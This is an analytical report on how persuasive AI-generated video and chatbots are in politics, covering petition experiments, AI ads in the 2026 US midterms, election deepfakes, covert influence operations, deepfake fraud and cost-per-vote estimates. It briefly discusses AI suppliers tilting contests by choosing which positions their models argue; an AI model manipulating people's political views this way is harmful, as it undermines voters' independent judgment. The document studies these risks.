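Most of the video experiments measured attitudes or intentions, and the best evidence on whether people act again comes from AI conversations. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and submitted the form. In the first study, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral subject. In the second, the average increase across eight persuasion strategies was 19.7 points.

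The versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These correlations are imprecise because there are so few data points; the 95% interval for the first runs from about −0.5 to 0.5.

A more direct comparison supports the same conclusion. In the first study, telling the AI to use information raised support for the petitions by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but both had nearly the same effect on signing. In the second, the information strategy was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

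The likely reason is that persuasion and mobilization affect different people. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who did. Lin and colleagues found a similar split in the American election. Their chatbots made a candidate's own supporters more likely to say they would vote, while most of the change in candidate preference came from opponents.

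AI can sometimes change both attitudes and actions. In the contest with human experts, AI changed opinions more than professional canvassers did, and in a separate experiment it also raised more money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7. The AI's messages differed between the two experiments, though, because the researchers instructed it to use facts about policy in the first and facts about what a donation achieves in the second. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus and could not detect an effect on giving from either the AI or the canvassers.

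For video, the mismatch matters most when the sender wants donations, turnout or purchases. Video is slightly better than text at changing how much people agree, for example, but that doesn't show how much it would add to donations. Signing a petition is also easier than most of these actions, so the large effects on signing may not carry over to them. The evidence is less of a problem for studies of vote choice, because winning over an opponent does require changing a preference, and a stated vote is closer to a real vote than an opinion on a petition is to signing it.

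The same problem reduces the value of testing many versions. Suppose a campaign wants donations but picks the video that changes attitudes most. Its expected gain in donations is the gain from the earlier formula, with τ now the spread of the videos' effects on donations, multiplied by the correlation between the videos' effects on attitudes and their effects on donations. At a correlation of 0.5, the campaign keeps half of the gain. At 0.05, it keeps almost none and would do better to test the videos on donations directly.

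## What happened when campaigns and propagandists used generated video

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent about $187 million to show AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Researchers can observe what the ads cost, roughly how many people some of them reached, and whether they carried a label, but not how many votes they changed, because no campaign has reported withholding the ads from a random group of voters.

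### The ads of the 2026 midterms

The best counts come from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising. Its researchers followed news reports about AI ads, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and looked for AI visuals in the ads they were already tracking, as they explain in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The counts cover broadcast television, streaming television and online ads. Rogelberg reports the October count, and the figures in the last row are Deck's.

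| Date of count | Ads found | Spending | Share from Republican candidates and their allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | – |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% of ads, 83% of spending |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 81% of ads, 88% of spending |
| After the election | – | $187 million | 90% of ads |

The final 90% may be a share of spending rather than of ads, because campaigns would have had to release about 200 more AI ads after October 11, all of them Republican, to raise the Republican share of ads from 81% to 90%.

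All of these counts are too low. Franz, a co-director of the project, says in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that his team catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses of AI. A campaign may use AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. The ads that researchers and reporters notice are therefore probably stranger than the typical AI ad.

The growth since 2024 was clearly large, but its size is also less certain than the ratio suggests, because the Wesleyan researchers found less than $50,000 of spending that year and campaigns had reason to hide their use of AI. *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (The Star, 2024) reports that three companies selling AI campaign tools said their customers bought only on condition that the public never found out. Brookings reports that its own database of election-related AI content and three others each held fewer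 than 100 examples a few months after the 2024 election.

Nearly all of the $137 million that campaigns had spent on known AI ads since the start of the election cycle went to showing the ads. If each of the 220 ads found by October had cost $1,300 to make, invideo's price for a brand film, production would have come to $286,000, or 0.2% of the total. Without AI video, campaigns would probably have spent most of the rest on showing ordinary ads. The $137 million was also a small part of political advertising. In the two weeks to October 11, the two sides spent $463 million on Senate races alone, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), more than three times the total for AI ads.

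Many of the ads placed an opponent in an invented scene. Republicans used AI to show their opponents beside polarizing Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). An ad in the race for governor of Maine showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) mentions scenes with upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card. Senator John Cornyn of Texas posted a video depicting a rival, Wesley Hunt, as a show dog, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

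Campaigns made such attacks long before AI, with edited photographs, cartoons and actors. Most of these ads should be compared with those older methods. This differs from comparing a convincing fake with a written lie, because viewers could tell, for example, that the video of Hunt as a dog was not a recording.

### Few labels, and little sign of personalization

In the September count, 69% of the AI ads had no disclaimer, and these accounted for 78% of the spending. Average spending was therefore about $550,000 per unlabeled ad and about $350,000 per labeled one. The true share of unlabeled ads is probably higher, because disclaimers are one way researchers find AI ads.

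No federal law requires campaigns to label AI-generated video, so leaving the label out is often legal. Campaigns also have a reason to leave it out, because labels made candidates less appealing in some experiments. Oregon has a two-year-old disclosure law, and the state is investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican primary for Congress, broke it with a series of AI videos on social media, according to OPB (2026).

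The known ads were made for large audiences. By October 11, campaigns had spent an average of $623,000 to show each one, which at $20 per thousand would buy about 31 million showings. A campaign with a thousand versions of an ad would spend far less on each. The counts can't rule out personalization, because they would not include videos that a campaign sent to individual voters by text or email. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* lists personalized outreach among the uses of AI in 2026, and in 2024 companies already offered digital copies of candidates that could greet constituents. Most American campaigns turned those products down, partly because their own polls found that voters were nervous about AI.

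Javaid's *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026), an NPR radio report on the midterms, describes narrow targeting as still to come, with AI companies collecting data for it during the election cycle. The midterms were therefore mainly a test of cheap production and invented scenes, and they provide almost no evidence about tailoring videos to many different groups.

### The Senate race in Texas

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, faced several kinds of generated video. His opponent, state attorney general Ken Paxton, ran an ad in which a generated Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a made-up monologue on God and gender. In other clips, a generated Talarico read out posts the real candidate had written, according to PolitiFact. A conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, made an ad in which a generated Talarico sang a parody of "My Favorite Things" in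 a dress. Tuquero reported in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* (2026) that people viewed that ad millions of times, but view counts don't show how many of the viewers could vote in Texas.

The obvious baseline for the clips with real posts is to show the posts on screen. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, thinks Paxton would have done better that way. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), she argues that Paxton needlessly incurred the public's distrust of AI. Video persuades slightly better than a transcript, but a modest backlash could cancel that advantage.

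Talarico tried to cause such a backlash. In one ad he walked past rows of televisions playing the attacks and denied them one by one. Another ad, about data centers, carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI" (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). Replying to the attacks meant paying to show voters pieces of his opponents' ads and using airtime that could have gone to his own proposals. Whether the replies helped him is as uncertain as the effect of the attacks.

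### Why losing proves little

Talarico won. In NPR's main report on the subject, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) describes him as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year and reports "bruising" Republican losses up and down the ballot. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

The title's claim may be right, but losses can't prove it. Paxton might have lost by more without the AI ads, or by less with ordinary ads in their place. In the two weeks to October 11, his side spent 73% of the $96 million that went to ads in the race. If his loss showed that his AI ads failed, it would also show that all his side's ordinary ads failed.

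Comparing candidates who used AI ads with those who didn't across many races would make the national swing against Republicans look like an effect of AI, because Republicans made nearly all of the AI ads. Comparing Republicans only with other Republicans would remove the swing, but it wouldn't account for why some of them chose AI. A candidate who is behind may take more risks, and groups with money to spend put it into close races. Ridout, another co-director of the Wesleyan project, suggests that Republicans used more AI because their voters view it more favorably. If so, AI ads could affect Democratic voters quite differently.

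Even without these problems, there are too few races. Suppose researchers compare 50 Republicans who used generated ads with 200 who didn't. They adjust for how each district voted before, and the results still vary by a standard deviation of 4 percentage points for reasons they can't predict. The standard error of the difference is then

4 × √(1/50 + 1/200) ≈ 0.63 points

An effect would have to be about 1.8 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. That is two and a half times the effect of an ordinary presidential ad in the 2016 survey experiments, and 18 times the added effect of 0.1 points in the opening example. Generated ads could therefore have been considerably better or worse than ordinary ones without producing a detectable difference in the results.

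A campaign's win is also poor evidence that its generated video persuaded voters. In Indonesia's 2024 election, the Golkar party circulated a generated video of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. NPR (2024) reported that Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, became president soon afterward. He might have won just as easily without the video.

A campaign could learn much more by randomly choosing which television markets see the generated ad and which see an ordinary one. Rick Perry's campaign randomized its advertising in Texas this way in 2006, but the experiment had a margin of error of about three points, so it could detect only a large difference between two ads.

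### Attention, money and morale

Some generated videos may not be meant to win over voters. Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star, used AI videos in his 2026 campaign for mayor of Los Angeles. FiftyPlusOne suggests that the videos mainly excite online influencers who already like him and will spread them. That can bring him followers, donations and a national profile, but few of the people the videos reach this way can vote in Los Angeles. FiftyPlusOne calls this explanation speculation and gives no figures for what Pratt gained.

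Such a video could still help a campaign by raising money. Suppose 5 million people watch a free clip, 5% of them can vote in the race, and one viewer in a thousand gives $25. The clip reaches only 250,000 possible voters but raises $125,000. At $20 per thousand showings, that money buys 6.25 million showings of an ordinary ad, all to people who can vote in the race. The donations would help the campaign far more than the clip's direct effect on viewers. If only one viewer in 100,000 gives, the donations buy just 62,500 showings and the advantage disappears, so the argument depends on the donation rate, which only campaigns know.

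The argument fits free posts on social media much better than the ads in the Wesleyan counts. Someone who wants a video to spread among admirers doesn't need to buy time on broadcast television, where most viewers have not chosen to follow the candidate. Still, the two aims can go together, since news coverage of a strange ad reaches people for free, and strategists quoted by The Express Tribune value AI video for satire that people will watch and share.

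Republicans also said they use AI because it makes ads cheaper and easier to produce, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Campaigns can spend the savings on showing ads more often, so the rapid uptake of AI is not evidence that they have found it more persuasive.

Strange ads don't always get attention, though. In a Republican runoff in Alabama, Wes Allen released an ad in which an AI-generated raccoon claimed to be his opponent's pet and accused the opponent of voting with a fake ID. The ad didn't catch on, and many people called it creepy, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns*.

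Generated video could also do harm without persuading anyone of a particular claim. The legal scholar Nathaniel Persily told Axios that the larger danger is that politicians will dismiss genuine recordings as deepfakes. Ridout worries that voters will stop believing anything they see. The experiments with the invented official John Carter make this plausible, since a general reminder that deepfakes exist made people doubt a genuine video. Election results, counts of AI ads, and studies that measure only support for a candidate wouldn't reveal this kind of harm.

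### Elections in India and Ireland

Indian campaigns used personalized AI messages on a large scale in 2024. In *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes* (2024), Christopher and Bansal reported more than 50 million calls with AI-cloned voices in the two months before voting began. Companies also sold campaigns messages in which a digital copy of a politician greeted each voter by name. NPR also found simpler material circulating, such as AI-generated memes that a trader in Jaipur received from friends on WhatsApp.

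These numbers show that a campaign can produce and deliver personalized messages to tens of millions of people. But most of the calls were audio only, and the count includes calls that people hung up on after two seconds. The WhatsApp experiment with the eco-friendly retailer is still better evidence of how Indians respond to such messages, although it measured clicks on ads for household products.

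A more dangerous kind of fake appeared in Ireland in October 2025, a few days before the presidential election. A deepfake imitating a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Connolly, who was already well ahead in the polls, won with about 63% of the vote.

A fake withdrawal works if supporters believe it and stay at home, even if their opinion of the candidate doesn't change. Video is more useful for this than for arguing about policy, because it adds more to belief in an event than to agreement with a claim. The Social Science Research Council lists a case from the United States in which a caller with a cloned voice of President Biden urged people not to vote in a 2024 primary. Connolly won by a large margin, so the fake didn't decide the election, but some supporters may still have stayed at home, and in a closer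 race a small number could have mattered. However, the candidate and every newsroom in the country could deny the story at once, which is harder to do with a vague accusation about something that happened in private.

### Covert operations

An open campaign can buy an audience for its videos. Covert propagandists have more trouble doing so, even when video is cheap to make, because platforms remove their accounts and paying for ads can expose them.

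In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence operation, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research center in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written social media comments drew little attention.

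Both operations relied mainly on forged documents and articles, neither of which requires generated video. They seem to have benefited most from borrowing the credibility and audience of a research center with real employees or an outlet with existing readers. The comments had no borrowed credibility or audience. But OpenAI mainly sees what people do with its own products, so the same operators may have made videos with other companies' tools.

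An earlier operation did rely on generated video. Graphika, a company that investigates online influence campaigns, described it in *Deepfake It Till You Make It* (2023). A pro-Chinese network posted clips from an invented outlet called Wolf News, whose presenters were avatars made with commercial software. Each clip got at most a few hundred views. If 300 people watched one and it persuaded them as well as an ordinary ad does in a survey, it would have changed about two people's minds. The presenters were stiff by today's standards, and a current model would make far better ones. But better presenters can't persuade people who never see the video, and accounts without real followers have few ways to reach them.

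Even propagandists who find an audience may mostly reach people who already agree with them. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election and its relationship to attitudes and voting behavior* (2023), Eady and co-authors combined repeated surveys of about 1,500 Americans with data on which posts could have appeared in their Twitter feeds. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts. Exposure was concentrated among people who strongly identified as Republicans, who needed little persuading to support Donald Trump. Respondents saw far more posts from American news media and politicians than from the Russian accounts. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

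This is stronger evidence than an election result, because the researchers followed the same people over time and knew roughly what each had seen. But it wasn't an experiment, and people who followed accounts that shared Russian posts differed from those who didn't. A sample of 1,500 could also easily be too small to detect an effect of half a point, and most of the posts were short texts, not videos. The study is most useful as evidence about reach, because it shows that a propagandist can get many views with hardly any coming from people whose votes are in doubt.

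Claims that AI had no effect on the 2024 elections deserve the same caution as NPR's title. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's European elections, according to VICE (2024). The Social Science Research Council goes further, concluding that generative AI did not change the outcome of any American election. Few researchers dispute that far fewer deepfakes appeared in 2024 than predicted, and videos that few people see can't have much effect. That reasoning no longer applies to the United States after 2026, when campaigns paid to show such videos to millions of people.

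## What the measured effects imply for different manipulation threats

Election results can't show how many votes generated ads changed, but the measured effects of ordinary messages allow a rough estimate. The estimate multiplies five numbers:

added votes = people reached × share who really watch × baseline effect × proportional improvement × share of the effect that lasts until the vote

"People reached" means eligible voters whose screens show the video. The share who really watch accounts for all the persuasive effect an ad loses in ordinary viewing compared with a survey, where participants have to pay attention. The baseline effect is the ordinary ad's effect in a survey, and the proportional improvement is how much more persuasive the generated ad is relative to that baseline.

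Suppose a campaign reaches 1 million voters, its ordinary ad adds 0.7 percentage points (as presidential ads did in 2016), and the generated ad works 20% better. The 20% is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for votes. If everyone watches and nothing fades,

1,000,000 × 1 × 0.007 × 0.20 × 1 = 1,400 added votes.

If only a tenth of the effect survives inattention and fading, the generated ad adds 140 votes.

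Field experiments provide a check on the formula's result. The average effect of 0.13 points that Kalla and Broockman found in general elections already includes inattention and some fading, so this calculation leaves out both of those shares. A 20% improvement on that effect is 260 votes per million people, or 1,100 at the top of their confidence interval.

### Which input matters most

In a more careful central case, 14% of the people reached really watch the ad (the median guess of the experts Chen and colleagues surveyed), and half of the effect lasts until the vote. The generated ad then adds 98 votes per million people reached. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

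| Input | Central value | Range | Added votes | Source of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1 million | 300 to 42 million | 0.03 to 4,100 | A Wolf News clip; a month of YouTube ads |
| Share who really watch | 14% | 1% to 60% | 7 to 420 | The experts' lowest and highest guesses |
| Baseline effect | 0.7 points | 0.7 to 2.3 points | 98 to 320 | Survey averages for 2016 presidential ads and 2018 campaign ads |
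| Proportional improvement | 20% | −14% to 70% | −69 to 340 | Ipsos's test of generated commercials; microtargeting by one characteristic |
| Share that lasts | 50% | 9% to 100% | 18 to 196 | An effect that halves every two days, after a week; an ad seen on election day |

The 42 million is YouTube's own estimate of how many people a month-long American campaign could reach, as Chen and colleagues report.

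Reach affects the result far more than any other input in the table, and attention comes second. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about reach for digital content in general. The improvement from generation has a narrower range, but it is the only input that could make the result negative.

If every input except reach took its most favorable value at once, the generated ad would add about 9,700 votes per million people, or nearly one percentage point. That combination is very unlikely, since it requires an attentive audience, an unusually persuasive baseline ad, a large gain from generation and no fading. But the result is almost a hundred times the central estimate of 98 votes per million, so that estimate is only a guide to the order of magnitude.

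### How many votes would have changed a result

Each voter who switches from the winner to the runner-up cuts the margin by two votes, so the number of switches needed to reverse a result is just over half the winning margin. The last column of this table shows how many voters in every million would have had to switch.

| Election | Winning margin | Votes cast | Switches needed per million votes |
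|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa's 2nd congressional district, 2020 | 6 | 394,000 | 10 |
| Florida, presidential election, 2000 | 537 | 6.0 million | 45 |
| Michigan, presidential election, 2016 | 10,704 | 4.8 million | 1,100 |
| Georgia, presidential election, 2020 | 11,779 | 5.0 million | 1,200 |
| Colombia, referendum on the peace agreement, 2016 | 53,894 | 12.8 million | 2,100 |

At the central estimate of 98 added votes per million, the generated ad would have reversed the results in Iowa and Florida if it had reached every voter and all the added votes had come from the opponent. Florida's result decided the presidency. Reversing the result in Michigan or Georgia would have required an effect about 12 times larger, and neither state alone would have changed who became president. The estimate with full attention and no fading, 1,400 added votes per million, would have been enough in both states,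 so whether the ad could have reversed those results depends on the discount for ordinary viewing.

An estimate based on presidential ads clearly understates what a better message could do in a referendum when voters have no party label to go by. In field experiments, messages about American ballot measures changed votes by an average of 3.2 points. A 20% improvement on that would change another 6,400 votes per million, three times what the losing side in Colombia needed. The comparison with Colombia is loose, because the American messages were mail, calls and visits, and Colombians had been hearing about the peace talks for years.

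Nobody knows in advance which election will be as close as Florida's, and in a race that close, the weather or a badly designed ballot can matter as much as an ad. A sender who wants to be fairly sure of changing an election's outcome needs an effect many times larger than 98 votes per million.

### What free production is worth

Cheap generation also leaves the sender more money for showing the ad. Suppose an ordinary ad costs $15,000 to make. If production becomes free, a campaign that spends $5 million on showing the ad can buy 0.3% more showings, while one that spends $10,000 can buy 150% more.

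The added votes can be worth paying for even when they are few. At $20 per thousand showings and five showings per voter, reaching 1 million voters costs $100,000. In the central case, the ordinary ad wins 490 votes, or one for every $204, which is close to the $170 and $200 per vote in the studies of campaign spending. At that rate, winning another 98 votes with ordinary ads would cost about $20,000. A thousand generated versions at five attempts each cost $15,600, so a campaign could sensibly switch to them even though the gain would almost never change who wins.

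Chatbots have a different cost problem, because the sender has to get people to talk to them. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of winning one lasting supporter of lower college tuition for undocumented immigrants, using either a chatbot or a video. They assumed that either method would leave support 5 points higher after a month if everyone paid as much attention as in their survey. The video row with a 14% share is an additional calculation using the median expert's guess.

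| Method | Cost per person | Lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad, 1% of the survey effect survives | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| YouTube ad, 14% survives | $0.05 | 0.7 points | $7 |
| Chatbot, users recruited with Meta ads | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, users recruited on a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

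Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the chatbots' range in the published version as $48 to $75. The ranking depends on treating the two methods differently. For the video, Chen and colleagues used the lowest of 12 experts' guesses about how much of the effect remains outside a survey, but they assumed all of the chatbot's effect would remain. With the median guess, the video costs a seventh as much per persuaded voter as the cheapest chatbot.

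They had reasons to be cautious about the video. Field experiments usually find very small effects, and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. A lasting gain of 0.7 points would be more than five times the average effect on vote choice in Kalla and Broockman's field experiments. But the same caution should apply to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta's ads engaged less willingly than paid survey participants, so the chatbot's $74 figure may be too low.

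Newer models only partly change the comparison. When Chen, Kalla and Le tested four of them in 2025, conversations had about 1.5 times the immediate effect of a short video. If that advantage lasted, the chatbots' cost would fall by a third, to between $32 and $49, which is still several times the $7 for a video that keeps 14% of its effect.

The methods also differ in how many people they can reach. The survey site had about 110,000 active American users, so talking to all of them would win 5,500 supporters. Chen and colleagues calculate that YouTube's 42 million viewers would yield 21,000 supporters even if the effect were only 1% as large. None of these figures are costs per vote in an election, because supporting a tuition policy is easier than changing one's vote.

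### A national campaign and a local one

A national campaign already has good video, so it gains only the improvement over that video. If it reaches 5 million voters in a closely contested state, it would gain 490 votes in the central case. Its opponent can use the same tools, and equal gains would cancel out. The campaign could gain more by using cheap drafts to find a better argument, but campaigns could already test several arguments before generated video existed.

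A town council candidate with no previous video gains the whole effect rather than a fifth of it. Ads for obscure candidates also tend to work better. Suppose the town has 20,000 voters and the video adds 2.3 points in a survey, as the average ad did in the 2018 elections. If 14% of voters pay attention to it and half of the effect lasts, the video wins about 32 votes, or 1,600 per million voters. That is 16 times the national campaign's gain per voter.

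Showing the ad five times to everyone in the town would cost $2,000 at the same rate, about as much as the cheapest traditional video. If a finished generated ad costs $145, the candidate's total bill falls by roughly half, from $4,000 to $2,145. In a small district, 32 votes can matter. In 2017, a race for Virginia's House of Delegates ended in a tie at 11,608 votes each, and officials drew the winner's name from a bowl. The draw decided which party controlled the chamber.

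This is the clearest case of a large relative gain from generated video, but it need not involve manipulation, because an honest candidate with little money gains as much as a dishonest one. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will change politics most where it removes limits on what actors with few resources can produce. The advantage should shrink once all the local candidates have videos.

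### A foreign state without an audience

A covert propagandist who would otherwise post nothing also gains the video's whole effect. But in the central case, 300 views, the upper end for a Wolf News clip, would produce less than one vote even if every viewer could vote. To win 100 votes, the propagandist would need about 204,000 viewers who can vote in the race, and more if many of them already support the favored candidate. Making a thousand more clips doesn't help if each gets its 300 views from the same group of people.

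The estimate does not cover fakes that keep people from voting, such as the false report in Ireland that a candidate had withdrawn. If 100,000 of a candidate's supporters saw such a report on the eve of the election, and 1% believed it and stayed at home, the candidate would lose 1,000 votes, ten times what the improved ad gains from a million people. Nobody seems to have measured the share who would stay at home, but the effect would have little time to fade before the vote. A last-minute fake is therefore a more plausible way for a foreign state to use generated video than months of posts by accounts with no followers.

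### A platform that controls what people see

Unlike the propagandist, a platform already has wide reach, and it can also hide the other side's reply. The best available estimate of the effect comes from the 2020 Facebook experiment, in which political ads gained the user's own party an estimated 2.0 net votes per 100 users (interval −0.2 to 4.2). Suppose a state has 3 million users, split evenly between supporters of the two parties, and the platform hides one party's ads from that party's supporters. The other party's margin would improve by 30,000 votes, nearly three times the margins in Michigan and Georgia, with an interval from a loss of 3,000 to a gain of 63,000.

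That estimate is statistically compatible with no effect, and hiding ads from half the population would be hard to keep secret. The campaign would notice that its money bought nothing and could advertise elsewhere. Even so, the calculation shows that controlling distribution could be much more powerful than improving the video, and the platform would need no generated content to do it. If the platform also replaced the favored party's ads with versions that worked 20% better, the margin would grow by another 6,000 votes.

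Companies that run chatbots have similar power. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a contest can use the best AI, its suppliers can tilt the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* names state control of AI as the other main danger, because a government could build its preferred account of events into the models people consult. We can learn little about either situation from an experiment on a single ad.

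### Why averages mislead about fraud

A fraudster may need only one victim, while a candidate needs thousands of votes. In early 2024, Hong Kong police described how a finance employee of a multinational company received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with deepfakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25.6 million. The engineering firm Arup later confirmed it was the victim.

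Suppose fraudsters try this deepfake scam 10,000 times at $50 per attempt and succeed once, a success rate of 0.01%. They spend $500,000 and steal $25.6 million. At that rate, an experiment with 1,000 participants would probably produce no victims, and researchers might conclude that the deepfake persuades nobody. The average effect determines whether an ad is worth buying, but it is almost useless for judging this threat. The danger depends on how vulnerable the most easily deceived targets are and how much money they control.

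In fraud, the effect that video adds still depends on the baseline, which is an email or a phone call. The Arup employee distrusted the written message but obeyed after the video call, so the deepfakes probably made the difference, although a cloned voice on the telephone might have done the same. Most fraud of this kind needs neither deepfake video nor a cloned voice. In 2024, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 21,442 complaints about business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate executives or suppliers to obtain payments. Reported losses were $2.77 billion, or about $129,000 per complaint, out of $16.6 billion for all internet crime reported to the center that year.

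Those totals don't separate deepfakes from ordinary impersonation, so they can't show how much generated video has added. But they imply that if deepfakes made business email compromise 20% more successful, with the same number of attempts and average loss, victims would lose another $554 million a year. The same 20% improvement would gain a political campaign 98 votes per million people.

Fraudsters also get better feedback than campaigns. They know within hours whether the money has arrived, so they can test many scripts and faces and keep whatever works. Their video only has to convince one person for the length of a call, so it hardly matters if the effect fades afterward. The target can defeat even the best deepfake by hanging up and calling the real executive on a known number, and a company can require a second employee to approve every large transfer. Voters can't check an argument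 as simply, but they are much harder to persuade.

### Is attention or supply the limit?

The main sceptical argument concerns the first two inputs in the formula. Simon and Altay argue in *Generative AI and elections* that AI makes misinformation more plentiful but cannot make people watch more of it, because their time is limited. The internet already contains plenty of false content that nobody notices. People who consume a lot of it usually go looking for it because it fits their views, and a false caption or a crude edit is enough for them. More supply would change behavior only if some of this demand were unmet.

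On this view, a video's quality also matters less than its source. A shaky phone video shared by the BBC has more influence than a polished clip from a stranger, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve how a video looks, but not its source's reputation. The Wolf News clips fit this argument well, since their invented presenters had no reputation.

*Don't Panic Yet*, the longer paper from which Simon and Altay's article comes, also describes the scale of ordinary campaigning. Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta ads during the 2024 presidential election, and spending across the whole election cycle exceeded $15 billion. Any new video competes with more messages than voters can absorb. The paper also cites a meta-analysis covering 194,000 people in 40 countries, in which participants were good at recognizing false news and erred mostly by doubting true news.

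The best reply to Simon and Altay is that scarce attention limits the total audience but not any one sender's share of it. If a generated video draws viewers away from an ordinary one, its sender gains even though nobody watches more. A sender with money can also buy attention, as American campaigns did in 2026. An ad before a YouTube video reaches people who never went looking for it, so the size of its audience depends little on the demand for misinformation. Simon and Altay's argument therefore applies much more strongly to covert propagandists than to funded campaigns.

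They concede that AI content could have more influence where few messages circulate, but they see no reason why it should have more than authentic content would. In the town council candidate's case, however, there may be no authentic video to compete with it. Their election evidence is also from 2024, when AI-generated ads were still rare, although people's time is as limited now as it was then.

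### What could make the estimate too low

Ordinary messages have larger effects on topics that are less familiar than a presidential election, and newer evidence suggests that AI's added effect may be larger too. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue (at the 25th percentile) and 5.4 points among those who knew more (at the 75th). That difference is modest, and it comes from long conversations, not 30-second ads. On an obscure ballot measure, the larger effect of ordinary messages is a better reason for concern than any special advantage AI has with uninformed voters.

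Repeated exposure is harder to assess because most experiments test a single message. People are more likely to believe claims they have heard before, but *Don't Panic Yet* questions whether this gives propagandists much power. When people repeatedly saw false statements by Donald Trump, Republicans came to believe them more but Democrats believed them less, and the effect of repetition disappeared when people distrusted the source. The paper also cites the Acronym campaign, which showed 754 ads per person, but that experiment measured turnout, not opinions.

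Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. If the lasting effects of separate AI conversations added up, it would take about seven conversations to match the initial effect of one. Nobody has shown that they add up, and in the eight-week study of covert arguments, people who encountered more arguments did not change their minds more.

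Even if the effects of repeated videos added up perfectly, people would have to keep watching. A candidate can buy that attention for a few weeks, while a platform or chatbot that people use every day already has it.

The third worry is that better models will be more persuasive, and there is some evidence for this in conversation. Chen and colleagues found no consistent advantage for chatbots over campaign ads with models from 2024 and early 2025, but Chen, Kalla and Le found a clear one with newer models later in 2025. The four newer models raised support for the tuition policy by 18.8 to 22.4 points, compared with 13.5 for the video. On the minimum wage, they averaged 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an ad. The minimum wage comparison is less reliable because a technical fault replaced the ad with a blank page, so the researchers used an adjusted result from their earlier study instead.

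These gains do not carry over directly to video, for the same reason that the debaters could match an AI limited to their own speed. If video models improved enough to make a generated ad twice as persuasive as an ordinary one, the added votes in the central case would rise from 98 to 490 per million, less than half of what was needed to change the result in Michigan or Georgia. A tenfold increase in reach, without that improvement, would raise them to 980 per million.

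These replies are weakest against the concern about one-sided control. Rivals normally limit each other's gains by answering, and voters can compare what they hear from different sources. A government that controls the news, or a company whose AI assistant many people consult, can weaken both protections. The usual reply, that people have other sources and stop trusting a biased one, holds only where other sources exist and people can notice the bias. The small effects of ads in competitive American elections are poor evidence about places where either condition is missing.

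### How official risk frameworks treat persuasion

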